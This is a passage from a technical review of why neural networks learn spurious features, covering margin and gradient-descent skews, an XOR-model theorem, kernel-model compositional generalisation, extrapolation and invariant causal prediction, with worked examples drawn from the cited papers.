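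The same thing happened with pictures that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four image networks ignored the vehicles, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone. As in the cow-and-camel grid, nothing in the data makes the vehicle the right feature to use.

In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the linear feature so that it could give at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 7-slab features that were always right. Networks of six sizes still used only the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data, although any one of the slab features would have given 100%. Under the one-feature assumption this is a failure of learning, since many training examples contradicted the linear rule. The networks had mostly memorised those examples, reaching between 98.4% and 99.9% accuracy on the training data.

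### Geometric skew

Training can also pick up a spurious feature that is no simpler than the core feature, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied tasks that ought to be easy, because the core feature always predicts the label, a linear classifier can use it, and the spurious feature is sometimes wrong. They found that linear classifiers still use the spurious feature, for two reasons they call geometric and statistical skew.

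Geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier, the line that separates the classes while staying as far as possible from the nearest training example. If a line can separate the classes, then under some conditions gradient descent on the standard classification losses approaches this classifier as training continues indefinitely.

Suppose each picture has a bird score $c$, positive for waterbirds and negative for landbirds, and a background score $b$ of $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land. The classifier outputs "waterbird" when $w_c c + w_b b$ is positive. Thousands of training pictures show a bird on its usual background. Some of these birds are hard to recognise, with scores as weak as $\pm 0.5$. The few birds on the other background all happen to be clear, with scores of $\pm 2$ or stronger. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights, measured by $\sqrt{w_c^2 + w_b^2}$, that satisfy

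$$0.5\,w_c + w_b \ge 1 \quad\text{(usual background)}, \qquad 2\,w_c - w_b \ge 1 \quad\text{(other background)}.$$

A classifier that uses only the bird needs $w_c = 2$, so its weights have size 2. The best solution is $w_c = 0.8$ and $w_b = 0.6$, which has size 1 and therefore twice the margin. It classifies every training picture correctly, but it gives a hard waterbird on land, with $c = 0.5$, a score of $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so it outputs "landbird".

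Real data have a similar shape. On images of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate the classes grow with the number of examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the hard cases. The few examples that contradict the spurious feature (the counterexamples) therefore need much smaller weights than the whole dataset does. Let $r$ be the ratio between the two sizes, using the core feature alone. For a spurious feature with values $\pm 1$, the max-margin weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ satisfies

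$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

As counterexamples become rarer, $r$ falls towards 0 and the lower bound on the weight rises to 1. Flipping the spurious feature then lowers an example's score by 2, which reverses the answer if the example only just met the required score of 1. When $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards 0.

### Statistical skew

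Without the hard pictures, every bird score is $+1$ or $-1$, and the four groups sit at the corners of a square. The max-margin classifier then ignores the background, however rare the unusual pairings are, but gradient descent stopped after a finite time still uses it.

Let $p$ be the share of birds on their usual background. Starting from zero, the first step changes $w_c$ and $w_b$ in the ratio $1$ to $2p-1$, which is 1 to 0.9 when $p = 0.95$. With an exponential loss and very small steps, one can solve for the weights at every later time $t$:

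$$w_b = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}, \qquad w_c = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big].$$

The background weight rises to 1.47 and stays there. The bird weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, because examples the model already classifies well produce smaller and smaller gradients. The background weight is 37% of the bird weight at $t = 100$, 18% at $t = 10{,}000$ and still 11% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio falls in proportion to $1/\ln t$ in all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

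To test this on neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues included every training picture twice, once with a spurious feature that matched the label and once with one that contradicted it. They then duplicated the matching pictures until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates don't change where any example lies, so they can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and photographs.

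Reweighting the data so that both kinds of example have equal total weight sets $p = \tfrac12$ in the formula and keeps the background weight at zero. But it doesn't correct geometric skew in the max-margin limit, because the max-margin solution depends on the positions of the hard examples, which reweighting doesn't change.

### The XOR theorem

The skews explain linear classifiers, for which both features are equally simple. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a nonlinear network through training on a simple spurious feature and a harder core feature. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$:

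- The first two numbers determine the label, which is $+1$ if they differ and $-1$ if they are the same. This is the "exclusive or" function, XOR, and LaBonte and Muthukumar call it the signal.
- The third number is the spurious feature. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, the counterexamples.
- The other $d-3$ numbers are random noise.

Neither of the first two numbers carries any information about the label alone. The third number gives an accuracy of $1-\lambda$ without any help.

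The network has one hidden layer of $k$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x).$$

A neuron is "on" when $w_j \cdot x$ is positive and outputs zero otherwise. At the start, each $w_j$ has length $\theta$ and points in a random direction, and each $a_j$ is $+\theta$ or $-\theta$. SGD then trains both layers together on the logistic loss with step size $\eta$. Every step uses a fresh batch of $m$ examples, so the network can't succeed by memorising them.

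The theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows, and $A \ll B$ means that $A/B$ tends to zero. For a large enough constant $C$, it assumes:

- step size: $\log(d)\,d^{-C} \ll \eta \ll \log^{-3} d$
- number of neurons: $\log^5 d \ll k \ll d^{C}$
- initial scale: $d^{-C/2} \ll \theta \ll \log^{-5C} d$
- batch size: $m \gg d \log^6(d)\,\theta^{-2}$
- share of counterexamples: $\lambda \ll 1/\log d$

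Then, with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$, the network's accuracy after $T$ steps is at least $1 - d^{-C}$ on examples where the spurious feature matches the label (the "majority group") and at most $d^{-C}$ on counterexamples (the "minority group"). Here $T$ is proportional to $\log d/(\eta \log\log d)$ if $\theta$ shrinks like a power of $1/\log d$, and to $\log d/\eta$ if it shrinks like a power of $1/d$.

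So accuracy tends to 1 on one group and 0 on the other. Margalit Glasgow proved in 2024 that the same kind of network learns XOR from about $d$ times some power of $\log d$ examples when the data has no spurious feature. The network in the new theorem sees at least that many examples, apart from $\log\log d$ factors, and doesn't learn XOR. The theorem describes the network at step $T$ and doesn't cover much longer training.

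The theorem puts only an upper limit on $\lambda$, so it covers missing combinations, where counterexamples never occur. It also covers $\lambda = 1/\log^2 d$, for which the training data contain more than $d$ counterexamples when $d$ is large. In that case, under the one-feature assumption and counting the signal as one feature, the network's error is a failure of learning.

### How the spurious feature keeps the signal out

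The proof divides training into phases, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call Ia, Ib and II.

In **Phase Ia**, the network's outputs start near zero, so all examples influence the gradient about equally. Since the spurious feature usually matches the label, training pushes each neuron's weight on that feature towards the sign of the neuron's $a_j$. After about $\sqrt{\log d / d}\,/\,\eta$ steps, each of these weights has the same sign as its neuron's $a_j$.

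**Phase Ib: the spurious feature grows exponentially.** This phase takes about $\log\log d/\eta$ steps. In each step, the spurious weight grows by an amount proportional to $\eta(|w_{\text{sp}}| + \theta)$. The signal weight also compounds, but its constant term is smaller than $\eta\theta$ by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, ignoring powers of $\log d$. The signal affects a neuron's early growth only through examples in which it determines whether the neuron is on, and at first the noise nearly always determines this. By the end of the phase, the network's outputs follow the spurious feature.

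**Phase II: the gradients shrink and the signal stays small.** This phase takes up most of training. An example's margin is the network's output times the correct label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Margins are now close to some number $\gamma$ on the majority and $-\gamma$ on the counterexamples. The logistic loss gives an example with margin $u$ a gradient proportional to $1/(1+e^{u})$, so the majority examples contribute less and less as $\gamma$ grows. The spurious weight now changes in each step by roughly

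$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\,\big(1 - \lambda - \psi(\gamma)\big), \qquad \psi(\gamma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The signal's growth depends on those same gradients, so it continues, but slowly. The main term in that growth now carries a factor of $e^{-\gamma}$, and the signal grows by no more than a power of $\log d$ over the whole phase.

The network gets the counterexamples badly wrong, so they still have large gradients, but there are too few of them. At $\gamma = 3$, a counterexample has about 20 times the influence of a majority example (0.953 compared with 0.047). If 1% of the examples are counterexamples, their combined influence is 0.010, compared with 0.047 for the majority, and the spurious weight keeps growing. If 10% are counterexamples, their combined influence is 0.095, compared with 0.043 for the majority, and the spurious weight shrinks. In the theorem, $\gamma$ reaches about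 $\log\log d$, where a majority example has an influence of about $1/\log d$, so $\lambda$ must be much smaller than $1/\log d$.

### When counterexamples keep a constant share

If $\lambda$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, the spurious weight stops growing when $\psi(\gamma) = 1-\lambda$. LaBonte and Muthukumar reasoned that the spurious weight would overshoot this point and then shrink, which would weaken the suppression and let the signal catch up. Their simulations, with $d = 100$ and ten neurons, support this. When counterexamples were common enough, several neurons picked up the signal around step 500, and in larger networks both groups were eventually classified correctly, though some neurons still carried the spurious feature.

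They have no full proof for this case, only a calculation for a single idealised neuron. It starts with the spurious weight already at its resting value, $\sqrt{\gamma^\star}$ with $\gamma^\star = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. The signal then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^\star$. For a signal weight that starts at 0.001, the formula gives these times until it overtakes the spurious weight:

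| Share of counterexamples | Steps × step size |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 84 |
| 0.1% | 571 |

Rare counterexamples therefore delay the signal in this calculation but don't block it for good.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already seen much of this in experiments. They trained small networks on functions of $\pm 1$ inputs and varied how difficult the functions were to learn. The networks learned the core feature later when the spurious feature was simpler or the correlation was stronger. The strength of the correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose steeply. Even when the spurious feature predicted the label correctly 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, given unlimited fresh data. With limited data, the delay worsened final performance. Qiu and colleagues also found separate sets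 of neurons for the core and spurious features, and the spurious set persisted. For one family of functions, however, the network learned both features at the same time, which is a problem for training methods that rely on spurious features being learned first.

The separation may be less clear in deep networks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning occurs across all layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly losing the core one.

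Real training sets are finite, so a network can memorise the counterexamples. Training on Waterbirds reuses the same 240, and once the network has memorised them, their gradients shrink too and it has little incentive left to learn the bird. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* gives evidence that the step size affects whether this happens. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly, so the network gets counterexamples wrong with high confidence and they dominate the loss. Across several datasets, networks did better on a balanced test set when the counterexamples' share of the loss reached a higher peak. With small steps, the network could keep the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions. The XOR theorem assumes small steps, so the two results are compatible.

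### How easily a feature is learned and how well it predicts

XOR is obviously harder to learn than a single number, but it is less clear what "easier" means when the features are a bird and a background. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily a network learns to use it. Varying the two independently showed that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. According to the paper's theory, this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer, like the one in the XOR theorem, but not in a linear network.

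Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, do find a bias in linear networks. They trace the difference to how much the examples within a group vary. Suppose the groups are clusters whose centres lie at right angles to each other, all at distance 1 from the origin. With squared-error loss, the best linear classifier puts a weight of size

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

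on the direction of a cluster that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, where $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two with 2.5% each. If $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the weights are 0.49 for a large cluster and 0.05 for a small one. If $\sigma^2 = 0.001$, they are 1.00 and 0.96, so cluster size hardly matters. Squared error doesn't push for a large margin, so Lim and colleagues conclude that maximising the margin can't be the only cause of shortcut learning.

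The researchers also measured availability on real images. A network learns some patterns of output much faster than others because of how its outputs initially respond to small parameter changes. They scored each labelling of the training images by how closely it matched the fast patterns. For a pretrained image network on Waterbirds and CelebA, shortcut labels scored higher than the true labels, even though they predicted the true labels imperfectly. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's answers, which weakens this evidence. A more independent check used digits with a patch in the corner, and enlarging the patch made the shortcut more available.

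### Feature contamination

These accounts all assume that the spurious feature is correlated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks also learn features uncorrelated with the label, and that this may explain many failures usually attributed to spurious correlations.

In this model, core features point in one direction for one label and in the opposite direction for the other, while background features always have positive strength, whatever the label. Suppose a neuron has become active only for waterbirds, and a background feature has an average strength of 0.5 in pictures of both waterbirds and landbirds. Training on waterbirds raises the neuron's weight on that feature by an amount proportional to 0.5. Training on landbirds would lower it by the same amount, but the neuron is off for them, so they have no effect and the weight grows.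 In a linear network, every neuron responds to both classes, so the two changes cancel.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained this way reaches almost zero error on the training distribution but has a large error when the background features become negative at test time. The negative background features lower the neuron's total input and can switch it off, which also removes the core feature's contribution. Because these negative values never occur in training, the proof explains errors on new values but not on missing combinations of familiar birds and backgrounds.

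One can distinguish the two accounts by training a nonlinear network on data constructed so that the background is independent of the label. If only correlation matters, the network should learn nothing about the background, whereas feature contamination predicts that a nonlinear network will learn about it and a linear one will not. Simulations by Zhang and colleagues matched the predictions of feature contamination, including with other activation functions and optimisers. In a further test, which was only qualitative, they added red borders to photographs independently of the label, and visualisations of the trained network's features showed clear differences in colour.

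The independence has to be built into the data, because natural images can contain hidden correlations. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most of their cat and dog pictures blue and the rest green, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were green. They attributed the drop to a correlation, invisible to the eye, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

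Zhang and colleagues rely more heavily on an experiment with image models such as CLIP, which are pretrained on large, varied datasets. They trained new networks from scratch to reproduce these models' internal representations. The copies did about as well as the originals on the training distribution but much worse under distribution shift. On shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the copies closed only about half the gap between ordinary models and the originals. The researchers argue that spurious correlations in the representations should have hurt the originals and the copies equally.

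That argument leaves out the possibility that the copies lacked information. They learned the original's outputs only for the training images, and those outputs may not determine what the original would output for an unfamiliar kind of picture.

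## Theory: how a trained network computes its answer for an unseen combination

Mahajan and colleagues built additive structure into their training method to get the right answer for missing combinations. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) proves that a broad class of ordinary models has additive outputs on missing combinations without being designed that way, though these models can still get the answer wrong.

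### Kernel models

The theory is about kernel models. A kernel model turns each input $x$ into a long list of numbers $\phi(x)$ by a fixed rule, and training only chooses the weights $w$ in the output $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. One can also write the same output as a sum over the training examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i} a_i K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x') = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the numbers $a_i$. A neural network usually changes its internal features during training, so in general it isn't a kernel model. But if the network is very wide or starts from large weights, its features hardly change, and a kernel model approximates it well. Networks that start from small weights change their features more, and the approximation gets worse.

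Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many feature values they share. In Waterbirds, two pictures would have similarity $\kappa_2$ if they are from the same group, $\kappa_1$ if they share only the bird or only the background, and $\kappa_0$ if they share neither. The assumption ignores all differences within a group, and it means a model can't classify a new combination correctly just because, for example, gulls look like pelicans. A very wide network with random weights preserves this similarity structure if its inputs have it.

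### The term that drops out

Take a picture with bird $b$ and background $g$. Let $A$ be the sum of all the $a_i$, $A_b$ the sum over training examples with bird $b$, $A_g$ the sum over those with background $g$, and $A_{bg}$ the sum over those with both. Sorting the training examples by what they share with the new picture gives

$$f(b,g) = \kappa_0 A + (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)(A_b + A_g) + (\kappa_2 - 2\kappa_1 + \kappa_0)\,A_{bg}.$$

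The last term can differ for every combination, so it lets the model fit any training labels. But if the training data contain no waterbirds on land, $A_{bg}$ is an empty sum for that combination and the term is zero. This leaves only a constant, a contribution from "waterbird" and a contribution from "land".

With more than two features, partial combinations of features can also contribute to the output. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the output for a new input is a sum of values, one for each of its features and partial combinations that occurred in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. If season were a third feature, the sum for a waterbird on land in winter could include a value for "waterbird on land", provided that the training data had waterbirds on land in summer.

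In the grid of cows on grass and camels on sand, let cows have the label $+1$ and camels $-1$. A cow on sand shares its animal with one training group and its background with the other. If both features raise the similarity equally, the two contributions cancel and the formula gives an output of 0. The theorem also covers kernels in which a shared background raises the similarity more than a shared animal does. With such a kernel, the output for a cow on sand is negative, which means "camel". The training data don't show whether the label depends on the animal or the background, so the answer depends only on how the representation weights the two features.

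### The memorization leak

Lippl and Stachenfeld also studied a task in which the model has to output the sum of two symbols' hidden values, which are integers from $-4$ to $4$. The training set contains every pair in which at least one symbol has a value from a chosen set of $p$ values. If the chosen set is $\{0\}$, then $p = 1$ and the model sees 17 of the 81 pairs. These 17 pairs connect all the values in the graph test, which no smaller set could do, so they determine all 81 sums if one assumes additivity.

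The kernel model fits the 17 training pairs perfectly but shrinks its answers for the others. For a new pair with values $v_1$ and $v_2$, its output is

$$f = m\,(v_1 + v_2), \qquad m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

Here $S = (\kappa_1 - \kappa_0)/(\kappa_2 - \kappa_0)$ is the similarity gained by sharing one value, as a fraction of the similarity gained by sharing both. It runs from 0 to $\tfrac12$. At $S = \tfrac12$ the joint term has a coefficient of zero and $m = 1$, so the answers are correct. At $S = 0$ the model is a lookup table with no basis for answering anything new. (The formula assumes that the values average zero, both over all the symbols and over the chosen $p$.)

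If $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, then $m = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67$, so the model outputs about 4.7 when the true sum is 7. With $p = 5$, $m = 2/2.2 = 0.91$, and the output is about 6.4. An $S$ of 0.4 is realistic, since figures in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) put $S$ at about 0.43 for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. In random ReLU networks, $S$ falls towards 0 as depth increases without limit.

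The cause is which weights gradient descent reaches among those that fit the training data. In a kernel model that starts from zero, it reaches the weights with the smallest sum of squares, and that sum is smaller when several terms each contribute part of the answer. Part of each training answer therefore ends up in the joint term, which is absent for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this the memorization leak. More examples of the same pairs would not change $m$. The leak is a failure of learning, because an additive model without a joint term would get every sum right from the same data.

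In classification, shrinking an output doesn't change its sign, so the leak alone does less damage. Suppose a kernel model learns from waterbirds on water ($+1$), landbirds on water ($-1$) and landbirds on land ($-1$). Without a joint term, a waterbird on land would get $1 - (-1) + (-1) = 1$. If pictures that share nothing have zero similarity, the actual output is

$$\frac{2S^2}{1 - 2S^2},$$

or 0.47 for $S = 0.4$. The label is still correct, but a smaller disturbance in the picture could reverse it.

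Removing the landbirds on land from the training data would raise the output to $S/(1-S) = 0.67$, even though the data would then contain no examples on land. This is because land counts as evidence for "landbird" when those examples are included.

### The shortcut bias

A spurious feature can also reverse the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrate this with a task in which a context determines which of two other features matters. Their inputs were abstract, but the task is easier to follow with birds. Suppose there are six species and six scenes, half of them "water" and half "land". If the picture has a red border, the model should classify the bird, and if it has a blue border, the background. The test consists of waterbirds on land. In three versions of the task, more and more of these are missing from training:

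| Version | Missing pairs of species and scene, per border colour | Training accuracy from the border alone |
|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 1 of 36 | 51% |
| CD-2 | 4 of 36 | 56% |
| CD-3 | 9 of 36 | 67% |

In CD-3, 18 of the 27 remaining pairs show a landbird and 18 show a water scene, so the rule "red means land, blue means water" is right for two thirds of the training data. It is wrong for every waterbird on land, where the right answer is "water" with a red border and "land" with a blue one.

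A kernel model can solve the task in principle, because training includes every border colour with every bird and with every background. The model needs one term for border and bird, which is zero when the border is blue, and one for border and background, which is zero when the border is red. Assuming no term depends on all three features at once, the training data determine the right answers for the missing combinations, because three of the four combinations of bird and background are present for each border colour.

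Each kernel model scored either 100% or 0% on the missing combinations. In CD-3, models succeeded only if their representation encoded pairs of features strongly relative to single features, which depended on the network's depth and type of neuron. A much wider range of models succeeded in CD-1 and CD-2. The failed models had large weights on the context and on the combination of all three features. They used the shortcut for two thirds of the training data and memorised the exceptions, much as networks with a simplicity bias do.

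Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain a long-running disagreement about whether disentangled representations, which encode each feature separately, help networks handle new combinations. Two studies could get opposite results just because their networks differed in depth.

### How closely image networks followed the theory

To test the predictions on networks trained in the usual way, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the abstract symbols with pictures. They trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10 to train residual networks, which add connections that skip layers, and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They assigned the hidden values to the picture categories at random.

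The networks' average outputs on new combinations were close to a sum of terms for familiar parts. In the convolutional networks, this sum usually explained more than 95% of the variation on the context task. The networks' design would have allowed them to compute many other functions.

The memorization leak appeared too. On the addition task, the outputs for new pairs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too small, with more scatter in the residual networks and transformers. The outputs shrank less when the training set covered more values or when the two pictures were further apart, though distance had only a slight effect in transformers. In convolutional networks, greater distance leads to a less entangled representation.

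On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and worse than chance on CD-3. A network that was merely uncertain would have scored about 50%, so results below chance are good evidence that the networks used the shortcut. (When the digits were close together, the convolutional networks' accuracy on CD-3 did drift up to chance.)

The theory predicted the overall pattern better than the exact values. In the convolutional networks, $S$ changed substantially during training, so they were not in the kernel regime, and $m$ did not follow the formula. The formula also predicts the same result whether a new value lies inside or outside the range of the $p$ chosen values. This mostly held for the image networks, but with $p = 4$ the outputs shrank more when new values lay outside the range. Plain ReLU networks with abstract inputs departed further from the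 theory. After training on pairs that included $-4$ or $4$, they got all the sums in between exactly right, although the formula gives $m = 0.8$ for $S = 0.4$.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also examined 1,800 models designed to learn disentangled representations of simple shapes. The outputs were again mostly additive when averaged over many versions of a task, but $S$ did not predict which models made smaller errors. The theory's main assumption, that similarity depends only on the number of shared values, did not hold in these models.

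### When the representation can change

These kernel models cannot solve some tasks. Suppose a model has to decide whether two symbols belong to the same hidden class. A and B belong to one class, D and E to the other, and the pairs AB, DE, AE and DB are all new. The outputs for AB and DE should be positive, and those for AE and DB negative. But in an additive model, the outputs for AB and DE add up to the same number as the outputs for AE and DB, because both sums contain one term for each symbol and the same constants, so at least one answer must be wrong. If the training pairs show that A matches C and C matches B, then A must match B, so the model has failed to learn something the training data determine.

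ReLU networks that started from small weights solved this task. Their neurons developed identical weights for symbols of the same class, so a new pair had the same effect as a familiar one. Convolutional networks failed when the two digits lay on top of each other and improved as the distance between them grew. The limit on kernel models therefore comes from their fixed representation, and a network that learns its own features can overcome it.

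Learning a representation doesn't supply missing information, though. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, trained linear networks to represent entities as points in space and relations as steps between them. In Rydel's artificial worlds, relation $z$ always led to the same entity as $x$ followed by $y$. In one experiment, the training facts about $z$ involved different entities from the facts about $x$ and $y$, so the data didn't determine how the step for $z$ related to the other two. The networks retrieved only 3% to 11% of the withheld $z$ facts, and further training on the same data hardly helped. After Rydel added a single $z$ fact linking the start and end of a known $x$-then-$y$ path, they retrieved between 77% and 100%, depending on the networks' depth.

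The training objective also matters, and the kernel theory doesn't account for its effect. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compared image generators that predict discrete codes with ones that predict continuous values. The continuous ones were much better at producing new combinations, but the explanation is still speculative.

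Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test very large models. As a first step, Cheng and Lippl have since fine-tuned language models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters on rankings of, for example, nine sports teams. The training data gave the winner for each pair of neighbouring teams, plus one exception in which team 6 beats team 4. A kernel model learns a rank for each team and uses the joint term to memorise the exception. But the exception also distorts the ranks, lowering the teams above it and raising those below. If the joint term is strong enough, the model ranks team 7 above team 3, an error that never occurs without the exception.

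The language models mostly ranked teams correctly when both were on the same side of the exception. Results varied when the teams were on opposite sides, and some models did worse than chance. Cheng and Lippl also trained only the final layer, which keeps the representation fixed, as in a kernel model. In this setup, strengthening the penalty on changing the weights eventually made the answer for teams 3 and 7 systematically wrong, as the theory predicts.

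### Far from the training data

A missing combination consists of familiar values, whereas earlier work on extrapolation mostly studied inputs outside the training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the output of a ReLU network becomes almost exactly linear soon after the input leaves the training data along a line from the origin. They proved this for very wide two-layer networks. For example, a network trained on $y = x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$ continues as a nearly straight line outside that range. If the line has slope 2, the output at $x = 3$ is 5 instead of 9.

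Such a network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but the proof by Xu and colleagues requires training data in every direction from the origin. They point out that spurious correlations break this condition, as when camels appear only in deserts. If each picture has a bird score and a background score, both positive for water, then a training set without waterbirds on land has no data in the direction where the bird score is positive and the background score is negative. The three other groups are enough to determine a linear function of the two scores, but the slope of a ReLU network's function can change in the direction without data, so the proof no longer guarantees correct extrapolation.

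Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, can prevent linear growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single layer normalisation keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded everywhere. In their small experiments, plain ReLU networks continued the trend from the edge of the training data, while the outputs of networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

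Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that with high-dimensional inputs such as photographs, outputs instead moved towards a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This constant was often close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on Waterbirds, that guess would be a 23% probability of "waterbird", the share of waterbirds in training. The trend held across eight datasets of images and text, but not for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. Kang and colleagues attribute the trend to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker signals in the network's later layers, so that the constant bias terms dominate the output.

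A designer can use this by choosing the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer in a ten-way classification task, with $+1$ for a right answer, $-4$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average reward for naming any given class is $-3.5$, so a network that falls back on predicting the average reward for each answer will abstain. Their network abstained increasingly often as they added noise to the pictures.

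The kernel formula contains a simple version of the same effect. It gives the same output, $\kappa_0 A$, for every input that shares no value with any training example. But a waterbird on land shares a value with most of the training set, so there is no reason to expect a cautious guess. The below-chance scores on CD-3 show that the guesses there were not cautious.

Later work narrows where each pattern applies. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) limits the claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation. For models pretrained to make predictions from tables of data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves under simplifying assumptions that all inputs far enough from the data get the same prediction. In language models, the fallback can depend on a small part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*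 (2024) reports that Llama 2 7B increasingly answered "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions when its fine-tuning data paired other unfamiliar questions with that answer. When the fine-tuning data gave the correct answers instead, the model increasingly gave wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

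## Theory: causal models and invariant risk minimisation

Assuming additive structure can determine the answer for a missing feature combination. Causal methods instead assume that the relation between the core feature and the label stays the same across data sources while the spurious correlation changes. Whether this assumption helps depends partly on how the spurious correlation arose.

### Three sources of a spurious correlation

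A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, distinguish three diagrams that all link a label to a feature it shouldn't depend on. Here they are for birds and backgrounds:

| Source | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The label produces the feature | bird → background | Someone picks a background to suit each bird, as in the making of Waterbirds |
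| A hidden common cause produces both | bird ← region → background | Coastal regions have more waterbirds and more water |
| Selection links them | bird → kept ← background | An editor mostly keeps pictures of birds in typical surroundings |

Selection can correlate bird and background in a dataset even when the two are unrelated in the world. Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common, and the editor keeps every picture of a bird on its usual background but only one in 19 of the others. Then 95% of the birds in the collection are on their usual background. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute the cows on grass and camels on sand to this kind of selection.

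All three sources can produce a missing combination. In the first diagram, waterbirds on land are missing if the process never gives a waterbird a land background. In the second, they are missing if no region has both waterbirds and land backgrounds. In the third, they are missing if the editor discards every such picture.

The three cases differ in how one could get the missing pictures. If an editor discarded them, they exist and someone can collect them. In the other two cases, collecting more data from the same source will never yield one, so somebody has to change the process, for example by pasting a waterbird onto a forest background. A small sample can also lack a rare combination by chance. One can't tell from the training data which case applies, because all three diagrams can produce the same counts of birds and backgrounds.

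### Invariant causal prediction

An intervention is an outside change to how some variable gets its value. If one knows all the direct causes of $Y$, then interventions on other variables, or on the causes themselves, don't change how $Y$ depends on those causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this into a method for finding the causes. They assume that some set of variables predicts $Y$ with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in every environment. The direct causes are such a set as long as nobody intervenes on $Y$ itself. In the linear version, the method works like this:

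1. For each subset of the variables, test whether one regression with one error distribution fits all the environments.
2. Keep every subset that passes.
3. Output only the variables that belong to all the subsets kept.

The true set of causes passes with high probability, so with the same probability the output contains only causes. The user doesn't need to know which variables the interventions affected.

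Peters and colleagues give an example from experiments that switched off genes in yeast. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the experiments with interventions than in those without, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. After they accounted for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the two kinds of experiment no longer differed significantly. YPL273W is therefore a plausible cause of YMR321C's activity.

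The method relies on differences between environments. If the environments are identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns no causes. This is useful because the data can't identify any causes in that case.

Invariant causal prediction needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which pixels are not. It also tests subsets of the variables, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables give about a million.

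### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM to work with inputs such as photographs, where the model has to find the right variables itself. Their example has three variables in a chain, $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0, 1).$$

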